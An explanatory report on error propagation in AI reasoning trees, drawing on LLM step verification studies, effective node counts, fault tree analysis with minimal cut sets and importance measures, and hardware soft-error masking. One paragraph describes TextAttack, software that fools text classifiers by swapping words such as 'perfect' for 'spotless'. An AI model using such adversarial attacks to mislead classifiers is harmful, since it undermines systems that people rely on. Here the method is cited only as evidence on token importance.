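Most work of this kind now uses models instead of people as judges. The problems are usually mathematical, and the judge usually sees the whole solution. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had human experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. Only 42 solutions were correct throughout. The researchers then asked models to judge each step and counted a solution as accepted only if the model accepted every step.

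The best model, GPT-5, accepted 94% of the correct steps and 86% of the fully correct solutions. If its false rejections had been independent, it would have accepted only about 58% of those solutions, assuming they had the overall average of 9.3 steps. Shorter correct solutions could explain the gap only if they averaged fewer than three steps. More likely, the false rejections were concentrated in a few solutions or in the correct parts of flawed ones. GPT-5 caught only 79% of the wrong steps but rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, because catching one wrong step is enough to reject a solution. Flawed solutions had about five wrong steps each, partly because the experts also marked every step that built on an earlier mistake as wrong.

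So "all must hold" did better on sound arguments here than the formula suggests, and it compensated for missed errors in flawed ones. It couldn't make up for a judge that accepts nearly everything, such as Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model that caught 10% of the wrong steps and rejected only 16% of the flawed solutions.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) rejected a proof if any of several checks found a flaw. Majority voting hardly helped. According to the paper, a single check often misses a subtle flaw, so the checks that find it are outvoted. If each check independently has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, a majority of three finds it 22% of the time, while at least one of the three finds it 66% of the time. In a version that checked the whole proof and then progressively smaller parts, the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini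 caught rose from about 68% to 84%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

Some of that fall came from errors that the human graders missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini rejected a proof that human graders had marked as correct. In 10 of them, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, and only 4 of the objections were nonsense. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. A strict rule therefore rejects far fewer correct proofs when the judge rarely raises baseless objections.

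Other systems score each step between 0 and 1, then combine the scores by multiplying them, taking the lowest, or averaging them. *Position* (2026) recommends the lowest score as the conservative choice when each step depends on the others, and cites evidence that the least confident step predicts failure better than an average does. The lowest score is more cautious than the average, but if the scores are probabilities, it is the highest possible value for the chance that all steps are right, and is correct only if the errors overlap completely. For example, if twenty steps each score 0.95, the lowest score is 0.95, but the chance that all are right is 36% if the steps fail independently.

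The choice of combining rule can also change which argument scores higher. If an argument has nineteen certain steps and one scored 0.4, the lowest score favours the twenty steps at 0.95, while both the product and the average favour the argument with the weak step. But when Fadeeva and colleagues compared the three methods, the average accuracy of their system stayed between 61.7% and 63.3%. The system used the scores only to guide which steps it kept, and a vote between several finished solutions decided the answer, so a badly combined score could make the answer wrong only by causing errors in several solutions.

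## Tree depth, number of nodes and how many nodes matter

The all-or-nothing model uses the total number of nodes, N, as the exponent, not the length of the longest chain from a bottom node to the root, even though errors travel up such chains. In the 127-node tree with six levels of splits, the longest chain has seven nodes. With a 1% error rate per node, the chance of a right answer is 28% if all 127 nodes count and 93% if only seven do.

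### The critical path

The longest chain determines how long the work takes. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, describe a method for planning engineering projects. They call a job critical if the time available for it equals its duration. A delay in a critical job delays the whole project by a comparable amount. They call the other jobs floaters, because some can slip without affecting the finish date. *Ten Best Practices*, a guide from the US government's audit office (GAO), defines the critical path as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities".

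The critical path identifies the steps that can't run late without delaying the root answer. These are not always the steps where an error would make that answer wrong. Suppose the caterer takes three days to quote a price, and every other step in the conference tree takes an hour. The critical path then runs from the food node through the cost node to the root. The person checking the hall can start three days late without delaying the root answer, but if they check the wrong day, that answer is wrong. If hotel A is the slow one instead and takes a week to reply, it is on the critical path, but a wrong reply from it does no harm because hotel B has rooms.

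If every node is necessary, the shape of the tree makes no difference to its reliability. The 127 nodes could form a root with 126 children, a binary tree or a single chain, and the chance that all are right would still be 28%. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses this reasoning for AI agents that work out value-added tax. The task has five required subtasks. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of getting a case right is the product of the five success rates, however many agents share the work. (The rates themselves may change with the division of labour.)

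Depth limits how far a single error can spread. *Silent Data Corruption Protection through Efficient Task Replication* (2026) examines how many tasks in a binary tree a computer must redo after a hardware fault corrupts one of them. The fault can affect every task on the path up to the root and every task below the faulty one. On average, the computer must redo about twice as many tasks as the tree's height, or roughly 12 in a tree of 127. Errors can also spread downwards in question trees, when a node passes on a badly worded subquestion. But a larger tree still has more places where a first error can occur.

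### The effective node count

A better exponent is the effective node count, the sum over all nodes of the chance that an error there is fatal. It has a simple formula if every node above the bottom has b children, the tree has D levels of splits, and the transmission probability t is the same everywhere.

An error at the root is certain to be fatal. An error one level down has to get past one parent, which happens with probability t. An error d levels down has to get past d nodes in a row, so it reaches the root with probability t^d. There are b^d nodes at that level, and together they contribute b^d · t^d, or (bt)^d. Adding up the levels gives

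effective node count = 1 + bt + (bt)² + … + (bt)^D.

When errors are rare, the chance of a wrong root answer is roughly ε times this count, where the all-or-nothing model would have ε times N. For binary trees, the counts are:

| Levels of splits | t = 1 (all nodes) | t = 3/4 | t = 1/2 | t = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 127 | 32 | 7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 171 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 9,974 | 21 | 2.0 |

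Each level contributes bt times as much as the level above it. If bt is above 1, the bottom levels contribute the most and the count grows exponentially with depth, though more slowly than the number of nodes. With t = 3/4, the bottom level of the 127-node tree contributes 11 of the 32.

If bt equals 1, each level contributes exactly one node to the count, so the total is D+1. This is also the number of nodes on one path from top to bottom, but no path is special. An error at any of the 64 bottom nodes has a 1 in 64 chance of being fatal.

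If bt is below 1, the contributions shrink with depth and the count never exceeds 1/(1−bt), however deep the tree. With two children per node and t = 1/4, the limit is 2, and the root contributes half of it. Halving the root's error rate would help about as much as halving the error rates of all 126 other nodes. Wider trees need better masking to keep bt below 1, since t must be below 1/2 with two children per node and below 1/10 with ten.

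*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) proves a similar result about useful findings instead of errors. In a tree of AI agents that summarise what they receive, if an agent with b inputs keeps each one with probability 1/b, then on average one finding reaches the root, whatever the size and shape of the tree. The paper also measures how much research agents kept in practice. After a search with ten results, an agent's next message mentioned about 3.5 of them. After a search with one result, it mentioned that result 57% of the time.

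An agent can mention a result without relying on it, and reading search results differs from combining subanswers, so these figures aren't estimates of t. They do suggest a drawback of masking, though, because a node that ignores most of its inputs loses correct findings as well as errors. A low effective node count therefore helps only if the root answer still uses the information it needs.

### Unequal nodes and combined errors

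In real trees, t varies from step to step, so the chance that an error reaches the root is the product of the transmission probabilities along its path, and the count is the sum of these products. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (2026), on the analysis of uncertain costs, and *EML-AirComp* (2026), on calculations that use radio signals, both bound the error at the root with a sum of this form. Their factors describe how much each step can enlarge or shrink a numerical error and, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1.

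The position of a masking node matters a great deal. Suppose every node in the 127-node tree passes on all the errors it receives, except the root, which passes on only a tenth. The effective count is then 1 + 126/10, or 13.6. If instead the root passes on everything and the 32 lowest combining nodes each pass on only a tenth, the count is 69.4. One masking node at the top therefore protects the answer better than 32 near the bottom, and an average value of t would not show this.

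In the conference tree, an error at the root, hall, rooms or cost node that flips its answer is always fatal, so these nodes add four to the effective node count. The three hotel nodes add nothing. If one in ten errors in a cost figure pushes the total over the limit, the four cost figures add 0.4, which makes the effective count 4.4 out of 11 nodes. With a 5% error rate per node, the chance of a right answer is about 80%, compared with 57% under the all-or-nothing model and 86% if only the three nodes on the longest chain counted.

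The count leaves out errors that are harmless alone but fatal together, such as wrongly marking both hotel A and hotel B as full. If the errors are independent and each has a 5% chance of occurring, both occur in 0.25% of runs. At 30% each, both would occur in 9%. The count also leaves out errors that cancel each other.

Errors may also not be independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that, in models' written reasoning, 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong step contained errors, compared with 3.1% of steps that followed a right one. If the nodes of a tree behave similarly, pairs of errors will be more common than they would be with independent errors at a 5% rate.

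*Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems* offers a more cautious method, which uses a set of "essential" nodes chosen so that whenever the root answer is wrong, at least one of them has made an error. The chance of failure is then at most the sum of their error rates, even if errors are dependent. In the conference tree, such a set needs the eight nodes other than the hotels, plus hotel A, because the hotels can only cause a failure if A and B are both wrong. Nine nodes at 5% each give a bound of 45%, slightly worse than the 43% failure rate from the all-or-nothing model, though that model assumes independence. The bound is safe but too loose to be much use for this tree.

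### Trees that change shape and answers that several nodes share

An AI system that decides when to split a question can produce a different tree on each run. *Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems* models this as a random process in which each node either answers directly or splits its question into a random number of parts. If nodes have m children on average, counting nodes with none, and the number of children is independent of everything else, the formula for the effective node count holds on average with m in place of b.

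However, it is a mistake to put the average tree size into the all-or-nothing formula. Suppose half of all runs answer directly with one node and the other half use 127 necessary nodes. With a 1% error rate per node, the two groups succeed 99% and 28% of the time, which averages to 63%. The average tree has 64 nodes, for which the formula gives 53%. In practice, harder questions probably lead to larger trees and more errors per node, so it is safer to estimate reliability separately for easy and hard questions.

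When one subanswer feeds several parents, the tree becomes a graph, and an error can reach the root by more than one route. In the conference example, the number of guests affects the hotel bill, the food and the transport. If three people each work out the headcount, with a 5% error rate, and all three must be right, they succeed 86% of the time. If one person works it out and shares the answer, the success rate rises to 95%, because there is one opportunity for error instead of three.

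Sharing a source between nodes makes fatal errors more likely where the tree relies on redundancy. Suppose hotels A and B both have rooms, and the root is wrong only if the nodes for both hotels are wrong. If each node relies on a separate phone call that goes wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If both nodes instead read the same booking website, which wrongly lists the whole town as full 5% of the time, both are wrong in 5% of cases. An error on either route to the root would be masked if the other route were right, so multiplying probabilities along each route separately gives the website's error a zero chance of being fatal, even though it is fatal. For a shared answer, it is better to apply the but-for test to the whole graph.

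*FoE* (2026) represents the reuse of wrong results in a model's written reasoning as a family tree, which starts with a first error and in which each error leads to ρ further errors on average. If ρ is above 1, the expected number of errors grows exponentially with the number of steps left, so preventing an early error can prevent many later ones. Independent errors can also affect the same step. *AgentEval* (2026), which traces failures through graphs of agents' steps, misidentified the original cause in 28% of cases. In 41% of these mistakes, independent earlier failures had converged on the same step.

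### The claim that only 5% to 10% of tokens matter

Arbuzov and colleagues similarly argue that most of a language model's tokens shouldn't be counted in the exponent. Their estimate that 5% to 10% should be counted rests mainly on two sources, neither of which measured whether an error would be fatal.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, looked for the tokens in a long document that depend on distant text. They compared the probability that a model gave each token after reading everything before it with the probability after reading only the most recent part. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens became over seven times as likely with the full text. But a token can be decisive without depending on distant text. In a sum worked out line by line, each digit depends on the line above, and a wrong digit can ruin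 the result.

The percentage also depends on the cut-off. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted every token that became even slightly more predictable when the available text doubled in length, and found that these made up more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings.

Arbuzov and colleagues also point out that models which predict the key tokens well do better on benchmarks, with an absolute correlation of 0.96. This isn't surprising, because those benchmarks test understanding of long documents. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out reasoning, and there the key-token measure did worse than an ordinary average over all tokens, with correlations of about 0.6 and 0.82 respectively. The shortness of the reasoning may explain this result, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the 10% figure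 from government reports applies to reasoning.

The other source, *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), presents software for fooling text classifiers by changing a few words of their input. In one example, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in praise of an actor's performance makes a classifier label the remark negative. Across several attacks and datasets, the share of words changed ranged from 1.2% to 25.1%, so 5% to 10% is not a stable figure even for these attacks. More importantly, the attacks search for changes that fool a classifier while keeping the meaning, so "spotless" isn't an error, and the share of words changed is little evidence of how many words of a model's own answer have to be right.

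A more direct test is to have a model continue many times from different points in its answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5, an older model, and found single tokens after which its confidence in a final answer suddenly rose. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the 20% of tokens with the highest model uncertainty "forking tokens", but the researchers chose 20% as a cut-off and did not measure what share of tokens is decisive.

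Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for tokens after which the chance of a right answer fell by at least 18 percentage points. They took 1,610 solutions to maths problems by seven small models and generated 64 continuations from each point they tested. Only 358 solutions contained such a token, whereas if 5% of tokens were like this, even a 100-token solution would contain about five. Nearly a third of the 358 still reached the right answer, and the drop didn't always coincide with a visible mistake. In one solution the chance fell sharply twice, but neither drop came at the number the model had miscalculated.

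This doesn't refute the 5% to 10% figure, because Ko and colleagues tested tokens that the models wrote, and a correct token can stand where a wrong one would have been fatal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing it in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, by comparing alternative tokens at the same point. They chose points where a small model was unusually uncertain, tried every next token with a probability of at least 1%, and generated 128 continuations from each. On average, the final success rate differed by 7.3 percentage points between the best and worst tokens. Some of this gap is chance, because a success rate near 50% measured from 128 continuations has a standard error of about four points. Most choices at these points therefore seem far from decisive, although the alternatives were plausible tokens and not necessarily errors.

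Even if only a tenth of tokens matter, the benefit depends on where the errors occur. In the earlier example of a hundred tokens, counting only errors in the ten key tokens raised the chance of success from 37% to 90%, but this assumed that those tokens had the average error rate of 1%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect key tokens to have a higher error rate than the rest. If all the errors fell on those ten, their error rate would be 10% and the chance of getting them all right would be 35%, so the gain would disappear.

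If a fixed share of tokens matters, the chance of getting them all right also falls exponentially with the length of the text. If 9% of tokens matter and each has a 1% error rate, the chance of getting all the key tokens right is 40% for a 1,000-token text and 0.01% for a 10,000-token one. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, because even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of critical decisions. That is plausible for some books, but a percentage measured in government reports can't establish it.

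## Fault trees and the smallest sets of errors that cause failure

Fault tree analysis identifies which combinations of failures cause a system to fail. Rausand (2005) traces it to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which used it in 1962 to study the safety of the launch controls for the Minuteman missile. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) updated it for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. NASA was late to adopt the method. Early in the Apollo project, a calculation gave astronauts such a low chance of getting to the moon and back that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

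A fault tree begins with one undesired event, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Causes that the analyst doesn't break down further are called basic events and sit at the bottom. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one event below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, water reaches a reactor through a valve and either of two pumps. The top event, "no flow of water to reactor", sits above an OR gate because it occurs if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail. The failure of both pumps sits above an AND gate.

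For the conference question, whose correct answer is yes, the top event is that the tree's answer is no. The gates are the reverse of the rules in the question. The root is yes only if the hall, the rooms and the cost all work out, so a mistake about any one of them can wrongly make it no, and "all must hold" becomes an OR gate for failure. The rooms node is yes if any hotel has rooms, so it is wrong only if every hotel that really has rooms is judged full, and "any suffices" becomes an AND gate. This is de Morgan's theorem from logic, by which denying that X and Y both hold is the same as saying that at least one of them doesn't. Vesely and colleagues use the same theorem to turn a fault tree into a success tree by swapping AND and OR gates and replacing each event with its opposite.

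Combining nodes can make their own mistakes as well as inherit errors, so each needs a basic event for its own mistakes. Vesely and colleagues make a similar distinction in engineering. They say that a relay has failed if it doesn't close when it should, but if a problem upstream makes it close at the wrong time, they call that a fault rather than a failure of the relay.

### Finding the minimal cut sets

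A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no event can be left out. In the reactor example, the valve failure is one minimal cut set and the two pump failures are another. The valve failure plus one pump failure is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because the valve failure alone causes the top event.

To find the minimal cut sets, write an equation for each gate, with + for "or" and · for "and", and substitute until only basic events remain. For the conference, let R, H, M and K be errors made by the root, hall, rooms and cost nodes themselves. Let A and B be the errors of marking hotels A and B as full, and let F₁ to F₄ be errors in the four cost figures that are each large enough to push the total over the limit. The equations are:

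- root wrong = R + H + rooms wrong + cost wrong
- rooms wrong = M + A·B
- cost wrong = K + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄

Substituting the second and third into the first gives

root wrong = R + H + M + K + A·B + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄.

Each term is a minimal cut set, so eight of the sets are single errors and one is a pair. No error about Hotel C appears in any of them, because the hotel really is full and a mistake about it can't contribute to a wrong "no". In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) call a basic event irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal cut set.

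The algebra takes another step when the same event occurs in more than one place. In the earlier example where both hotel nodes rely on one booking website, let W be the website's error. Each node then goes wrong through its own error or through W:

(A + W)·(B + W) = A·B + A·W + W·B + W·W.

W·W is just W. We can also drop A·W and W·B, because W alone is enough to cause the failure. That leaves W + A·B, which has the same form as the expression for the valve and the two pumps. In a large tree, where such shared weak points are harder to spot, software can do the substitution.

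Caltais and colleagues distinguish what could go wrong, which minimal cut sets describe, from what did go wrong. But they prove that if the basic events that occurred are exactly one minimal cut set, every member of it counts as a cause of the failure. This agrees with the but-for test, under which wrongly marking A as full and wrongly marking B as full are both fatal when they are the only errors.

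### The conference tree's success rate

Assume that errors are independent, that each node errs 5% of the time, and that one error in five in a cost figure is large enough to change the answer. The minimal cut sets then have these probabilities:

| Minimal cut set | Number of such sets | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Root, hall, rooms or cost node errs | 4 | 5% |
| One cost figure is far enough out | 4 | 1% |
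| Hotels A and B both wrongly "full" | 1 | 0.25% |

The tree avoids a wrong no if none of the nine sets occurs. They have no members in common, so the probabilities multiply:

0.95⁴ × 0.99⁴ × 0.9975 = 78%.

The all-or-nothing model gives 57% for the same error rate. (The earlier estimate of 80% assumed that only one cost error in ten was large enough.)

Analysts often skip the multiplication and add up the probabilities of the cut sets, which Vesely and colleagues call the rare-event approximation. For the conference tree, the sum is 20% + 4% + 0.25%, or about 24%, so the estimated success rate is 76%. The sum is too high because it counts a run twice if two cut sets occur in it. Vesely and colleagues say it is generally within 10% of the true failure probability if that probability is below 0.1. The conference tree's failure probability is 0.22, and the sum overstates it by slightly more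 than 10%. This is good enough for most purposes, and overstating the failure probability is safer than understating it. The error gets much larger in large trees. For 127 necessary nodes, each with a 1% error rate, the sum is 127%.

The size of a cut set is also a less reliable guide here than in engineering. If each component fails one time in a thousand, as in an example from Vesely and colleagues, a pair fails one time in a million, and an analyst can often ignore pairs while there are single failures to fix. At a 5% error rate, a pair is only 20 times rarer than a single error. A tree with 20 such pairs would therefore lose about as many answers to them as to one necessary node. (An adversary who chooses where to place errors cares about the number of errors needed, not about how rare they are.)

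### Importance measures

Birnbaum importance compares the chance of failure with and without an error at a given node:

Birnbaum(i) = P(root wrong | i errs) − P(root wrong | i doesn't err).

Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, define the importance of component i as the probability that it is critical, meaning that, given the state of every other component, the system works if i works and fails if i fails. In a question tree, a node's importance is the chance that an error there would be fatal, allowing for errors elsewhere. An error at the hall node is fatal unless another cut set has already made the answer wrong, so the hall's importance is 0.95³ × 0.99⁴ × 0.9975, or 0.82. An error at hotel A is fatal only if hotel B is also wrongly full and no other cut set has occurred, so hotel A's importance is 0.05 × 0.95⁴ × 0.99⁴, or 0.039. The simple version of the effective node count gave the hall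 1 and hotel A 0 because it assumed all the other nodes were right.

Birnbaum importance also measures how much a small improvement at one node would help the whole tree. Cutting the hall node's error rate from 5% to 4% would raise the tree's success rate by 0.82 percentage points, while the same improvement at hotel A would raise it by 0.04 points.

Fussell–Vesely importance measures how much of the failure probability involves a particular error:

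Fussell–Vesely(i) = (sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets containing i) / P(root wrong).

The hall is in one cut set, with a probability of 5%, and the tree fails 22% of the time, so its importance is 23%. Hotel A's only cut set has a probability of 0.25%, which gives 1.1%. The two measures can disagree about what to fix, as the food figure shows:

| Error | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely |
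|---|---|---|
| Hall wrongly "taken" | 0.82 | 23% |
| Food figure far enough out | 0.79 | 4.6% |
| Hotel A wrongly "full" | 0.039 | 1.1% |

A large food error does almost as much damage as an error about the hall but happens a fifth as often, so someone with time to recheck only one answer should recheck the one about the hall.

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the failure probability. Failures are less concentrated in the conference tree, where the root, hall, rooms and cost nodes make up over a third of the tree and contribute about 82% of the rare-event sum. Still, an organiser who could either check these four nodes twice or ring a fourth hotel should check the nodes.

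### Common-cause failure

The 0.25% figure for hotels A and B is correct only if the two errors are independent. Engineers are wary of assuming this because redundant parts often come from the same factory or have the same maintenance crew. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three redundant components, each of which fails one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, all three fail one time in a hundred thousand, which is 10,000 times as often.

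The example uses the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that makes all the components fail together. The rest are independent. For two nodes with error rate ε, the shared cause occurs with probability βε. When it doesn't occur, each node errs independently with probability q, chosen so that its total error rate is still ε:

q = (ε − βε)/(1 − βε)

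P(both err) = βε + (1 − βε)·q².

For hotels A and B, with ε at 5%, this gives:

| β | Both hotels wrongly "full" | Success rate of the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 77.7% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 76.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 74.3% |

Even a β of 10% nearly triples the chance of losing both hotels, but it raises the whole tree's failure rate by less than half a percentage point, because so little of the tree relies on redundancy. In a tree that could fail only through ten such pairs, the same β would raise the failure rate from 2.5% to 6.8%.

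Shared causes also matter more when individual nodes are reliable. With β at 10%, they make a double failure almost three times as likely if each node errs 5% of the time, but about a hundred times as likely if each errs 0.1% of the time. So if the nodes are improved one by one, nearly all the remaining double failures can come from shared causes.

To find these weak points, Vesely and colleagues suggest listing what each component depends on, such as its manufacturer, location and operator, and then looking for minimal cut sets whose members all share a dependency. For a tree of AI models, the list would include the base model, the prompt and the source of information. The aim is to find pairs like A and B. A shared cause of errors at the hall and food nodes adds no new danger, since either error alone is enough to cause failure. If the analyst already knows the shared cause, as with the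 booking website, it is better to add it to the tree as a basic event. The beta factor is for shared causes that the analyst suspects but hasn't identified.

Dependence also complicates the importance measures. Miziuła and Navarro, in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, point out that definitions of Birnbaum importance which agree for independent components give different values for dependent ones. The values differ widely for hotel A. With β at 50%, changing only hotel A's answer from right to wrong would make the root wrong in 3.9% of runs, as before. But runs in which hotel A is wrong fail 40 percentage points more often than runs in which it is right, because an error at A is a sign that B is probably wrong too. The 3.9% figure is the right one for deciding whether hotel A's own answer matters.

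### A fault tree for three AI models

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied this kind of analysis to a system that reads web pages about chemicals and lists the official hazard statements. Three models read the same page, and a majority vote decides on each statement. Each model read the page for each of nine substances ten times. All three models are small or by now dated. On substances with two or more hazard statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70.

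Because a miscount is enough to ruin the result, the vote is a minimal cut set by itself. If the voter fails with probability v and at least two models fail with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)·Φ,

which is at least v however many models take part. With v at 0.1%, Tunctürk and colleagues estimated that the system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests. The range for the best model alone was 0.05% to 3.6%, so voting protected against the worst model but didn't clearly beat the best. With v at 5%, voting lost most of its advantage over the middle model as well.

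Tunctürk and colleagues rejected the assumption that models fail independently, because models often share a prompt, a source of evidence and much of their training data. They defined the shared fraction as a share of the best model's failures, and raising it from zero to 100% increased the upper estimate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. This small increase offers limited reassurance, because the best model hardly ever failed and so had very few failures to share.

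In the runs, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors by single models. The one failure happened when a server error removed one model's answer. The remaining two then had to agree, but one had left out a hazard statement. The analysis had no event for a missing model. Vesely and colleagues warn that fault trees contain only the failures the analyst thought of.

### Where the analogy fails

A reactor's water supply has the same job every day, so an engineer can draw its fault tree once, but the cut sets of a question tree depend on the correct answer, which nobody knows in advance. If the hall is really taken on 14 June and everything else is fine, the top event is a wrong yes. Only the hall node and the root can cause it alone, and the success rate rises from 78% to 90%. If all three hotels are full as well, a wrong yes takes either an error at the root or two errors together, one about the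 hall and one about the rooms. The root's rule has become an AND gate for failure, and the hotels' rule has become an OR gate, since one wrong "free" is enough to make the answer about the rooms wrong. The success rate is now 94%, with the same nodes and the same error rate. A single figure for the tree therefore has to be an average over the questions people will ask, weighted by how common each situation is.

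Fault trees also treat every event as something that either happens or doesn't, while a wrong answer can take many forms. A food figure can be too high by €500 or by €15,000. An analyst can partly handle this by splitting the error into several events. Suppose each cost figure has a further 1% chance of being between €5,000 and €10,000 too high. One such error is harmless, but any two use up the €10,000 margin. That adds six pairs to the list of cut sets, with a combined probability of only 0.06%. The possible mistakes in a written answer are harder to list. Tunctürk and colleagues counted the vote as failed whenever two models were wrong, although two models that leave out different hazard statements do no harm, because each statement still gets two votes.

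Finally, errors can cancel, which standard fault trees don't allow for. They are coherent, meaning that a failed system stays failed if more things go wrong. Caltais and colleagues include this property in their definition, and it is reasonable for equipment such as pumps. In the conference tree, however, hotel C's mistaken "free" can cancel the errors at A and B, and a root node that misreads its inputs can turn a wrong "no" back into a "yes". Counting such cancellations, by assuming that every error at a yes-or-no node flips its answer, raises the success rate from 78% to 79%.

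The difference is small because the tree is shallow and few runs have two errors. In a chain of 20 nodes, where each node passes on a yes or no and flips it by mistake 5% of the time, the final answer is right whenever the number of flips is even. This happens 56% of the time, compared with 36% under the all-or-nothing model. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so most of the extra correct answers are luck.

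## How computer hardware absorbs faults, and when it does not

The conference tree's 78% success rate relied on a guess that one cost error in five is large enough to change the answer. Engineers have measured the share of harmless errors in computer hardware far more thoroughly than anyone has in reasoning. Much of this work is about soft errors, in which radiation or electrical noise flips a bit without damaging the chip. For example, a neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging can release enough charge in a transistor to change a stored value.

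Many soft errors disappear before they reach a program's output, some of them in the circuits. A disturbance that begins as a brief pulse may fade as it passes through several logic gates (electrical masking) or arrive when the next storage cell isn't recording (timing masking). It may also have no effect because another input already decides a gate's output, as hotel B does for the rooms node (logical masking).

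If a wrong bit is stored, the program may never use it. The bit may sit in an empty slot, or the program may overwrite it before reading it. Processors also predict which instructions will come next, start them early, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. Some results that a program keeps also have no effect on its output.

### The architectural vulnerability factor

The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) of a hardware structure is the probability that a fault there changes the program's visible output. It is 0% for the branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which instructions come next, because a wrong guess only slows the program. It is close to 100% for the program counter, which tracks the current position in the program. Most structures fall in between because their cells hold bits that affect the output only some of the time. If bit flips are equally likely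 at any moment, a cell's AVF is the share of time it holds a bit that the output depends on. A cell that holds such a bit for one million cycles out of ten million has an AVF of 10%.

The failure rate then follows from the raw fault rate:

failure rate = raw fault rate × AVF.

Engineers measure both rates in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. Suppose a chip has 200,000 unprotected bits, each with a raw rate of 0.001 FIT. Together they have a raw rate of 200 FIT, or one flip every 570 years. With an AVF of 28%, the failure rate is 56 FIT, or one wrong output about every 2,000 years. In the early 2000s, IBM's target for one line of servers was at most one silent error per 1,000 years. The chip would meet this target, but a designer who treated every flip as fatal would think it didn't and add unnecessary protection. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would still produce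 a wrong output about once a week.

A chip's total failure rate is the sum of these products over all its structures. The effective node count is a similar sum over the nodes of a tree, with one error rate for all of them.

Intel engineers introduced the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) in 2003, along with a way to estimate it without injecting faults. They simulated a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2 on 26 benchmark programs and tracked whether later instructions used each result. They assumed that every bit mattered unless they could show otherwise, so their AVF estimates are upper limits. Only about 45% of the instructions could affect the output. Another 26% were padding that did nothing, and about 20% produced results that nothing used.

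The AVF averaged 28% for the instruction queue, where instructions wait their turn, and 9% for the units that execute them, partly because an instruction spends longer waiting than executing, so a random flip is more likely to hit it in the queue. These figures are now mostly of historical interest. They depended on the program as well as the chip, and the queue's AVF ranged from 14% to 47% across programs.

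The AVF also depends on what counts as output. If a programmer inspects a variable while debugging, the variable becomes part of the output, and errors in it are no longer harmless. Similarly, the error about hotel A would matter if the organisers also wanted a list of hotels with rooms.

### Four outcomes of a hardware fault

Engineers usually sort faults into four outcomes, which only partly match the three kinds of error in a tree:

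| Hardware outcome | What happens | Kind of error in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The output is right without any repair | Inconsequential |
| Corrected | A circuit restores the flipped bit | Recoverable if the flip would have changed the output, otherwise inconsequential |
| Detected but uncorrectable | The system notices the fault and stops the program | None of the three, unless a rerun succeeds |
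| Silent data corruption | The program finishes with a wrong output and no warning | Fatal |

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it find and reverse a single bit flip. It does this whether or not the flip would have changed the output, so the number of corrected flips overstates the number of outputs saved.

A simpler check can detect that a bit has flipped but not which one, so the system has to stop. This prevents silent errors, but it also stops some programs that would have given the right output. The equivalent in a tree is a node that reports a problem instead of an answer. The organisers then get no verdict on their conference, which is usually less harmful than a wrong one.

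### Processors that repeatedly compute wrongly

A soft error happens once, and the chip works normally afterwards. But in 2021, engineers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) reported processors that kept making mistakes. In *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju (2021) calls processor cores "mercurial" if they pass the manufacturer's tests but sometimes compute wrongly, often without warning. Mercurial cores are extremely rare, and a small change to a program can greatly affect how often they make mistakes.

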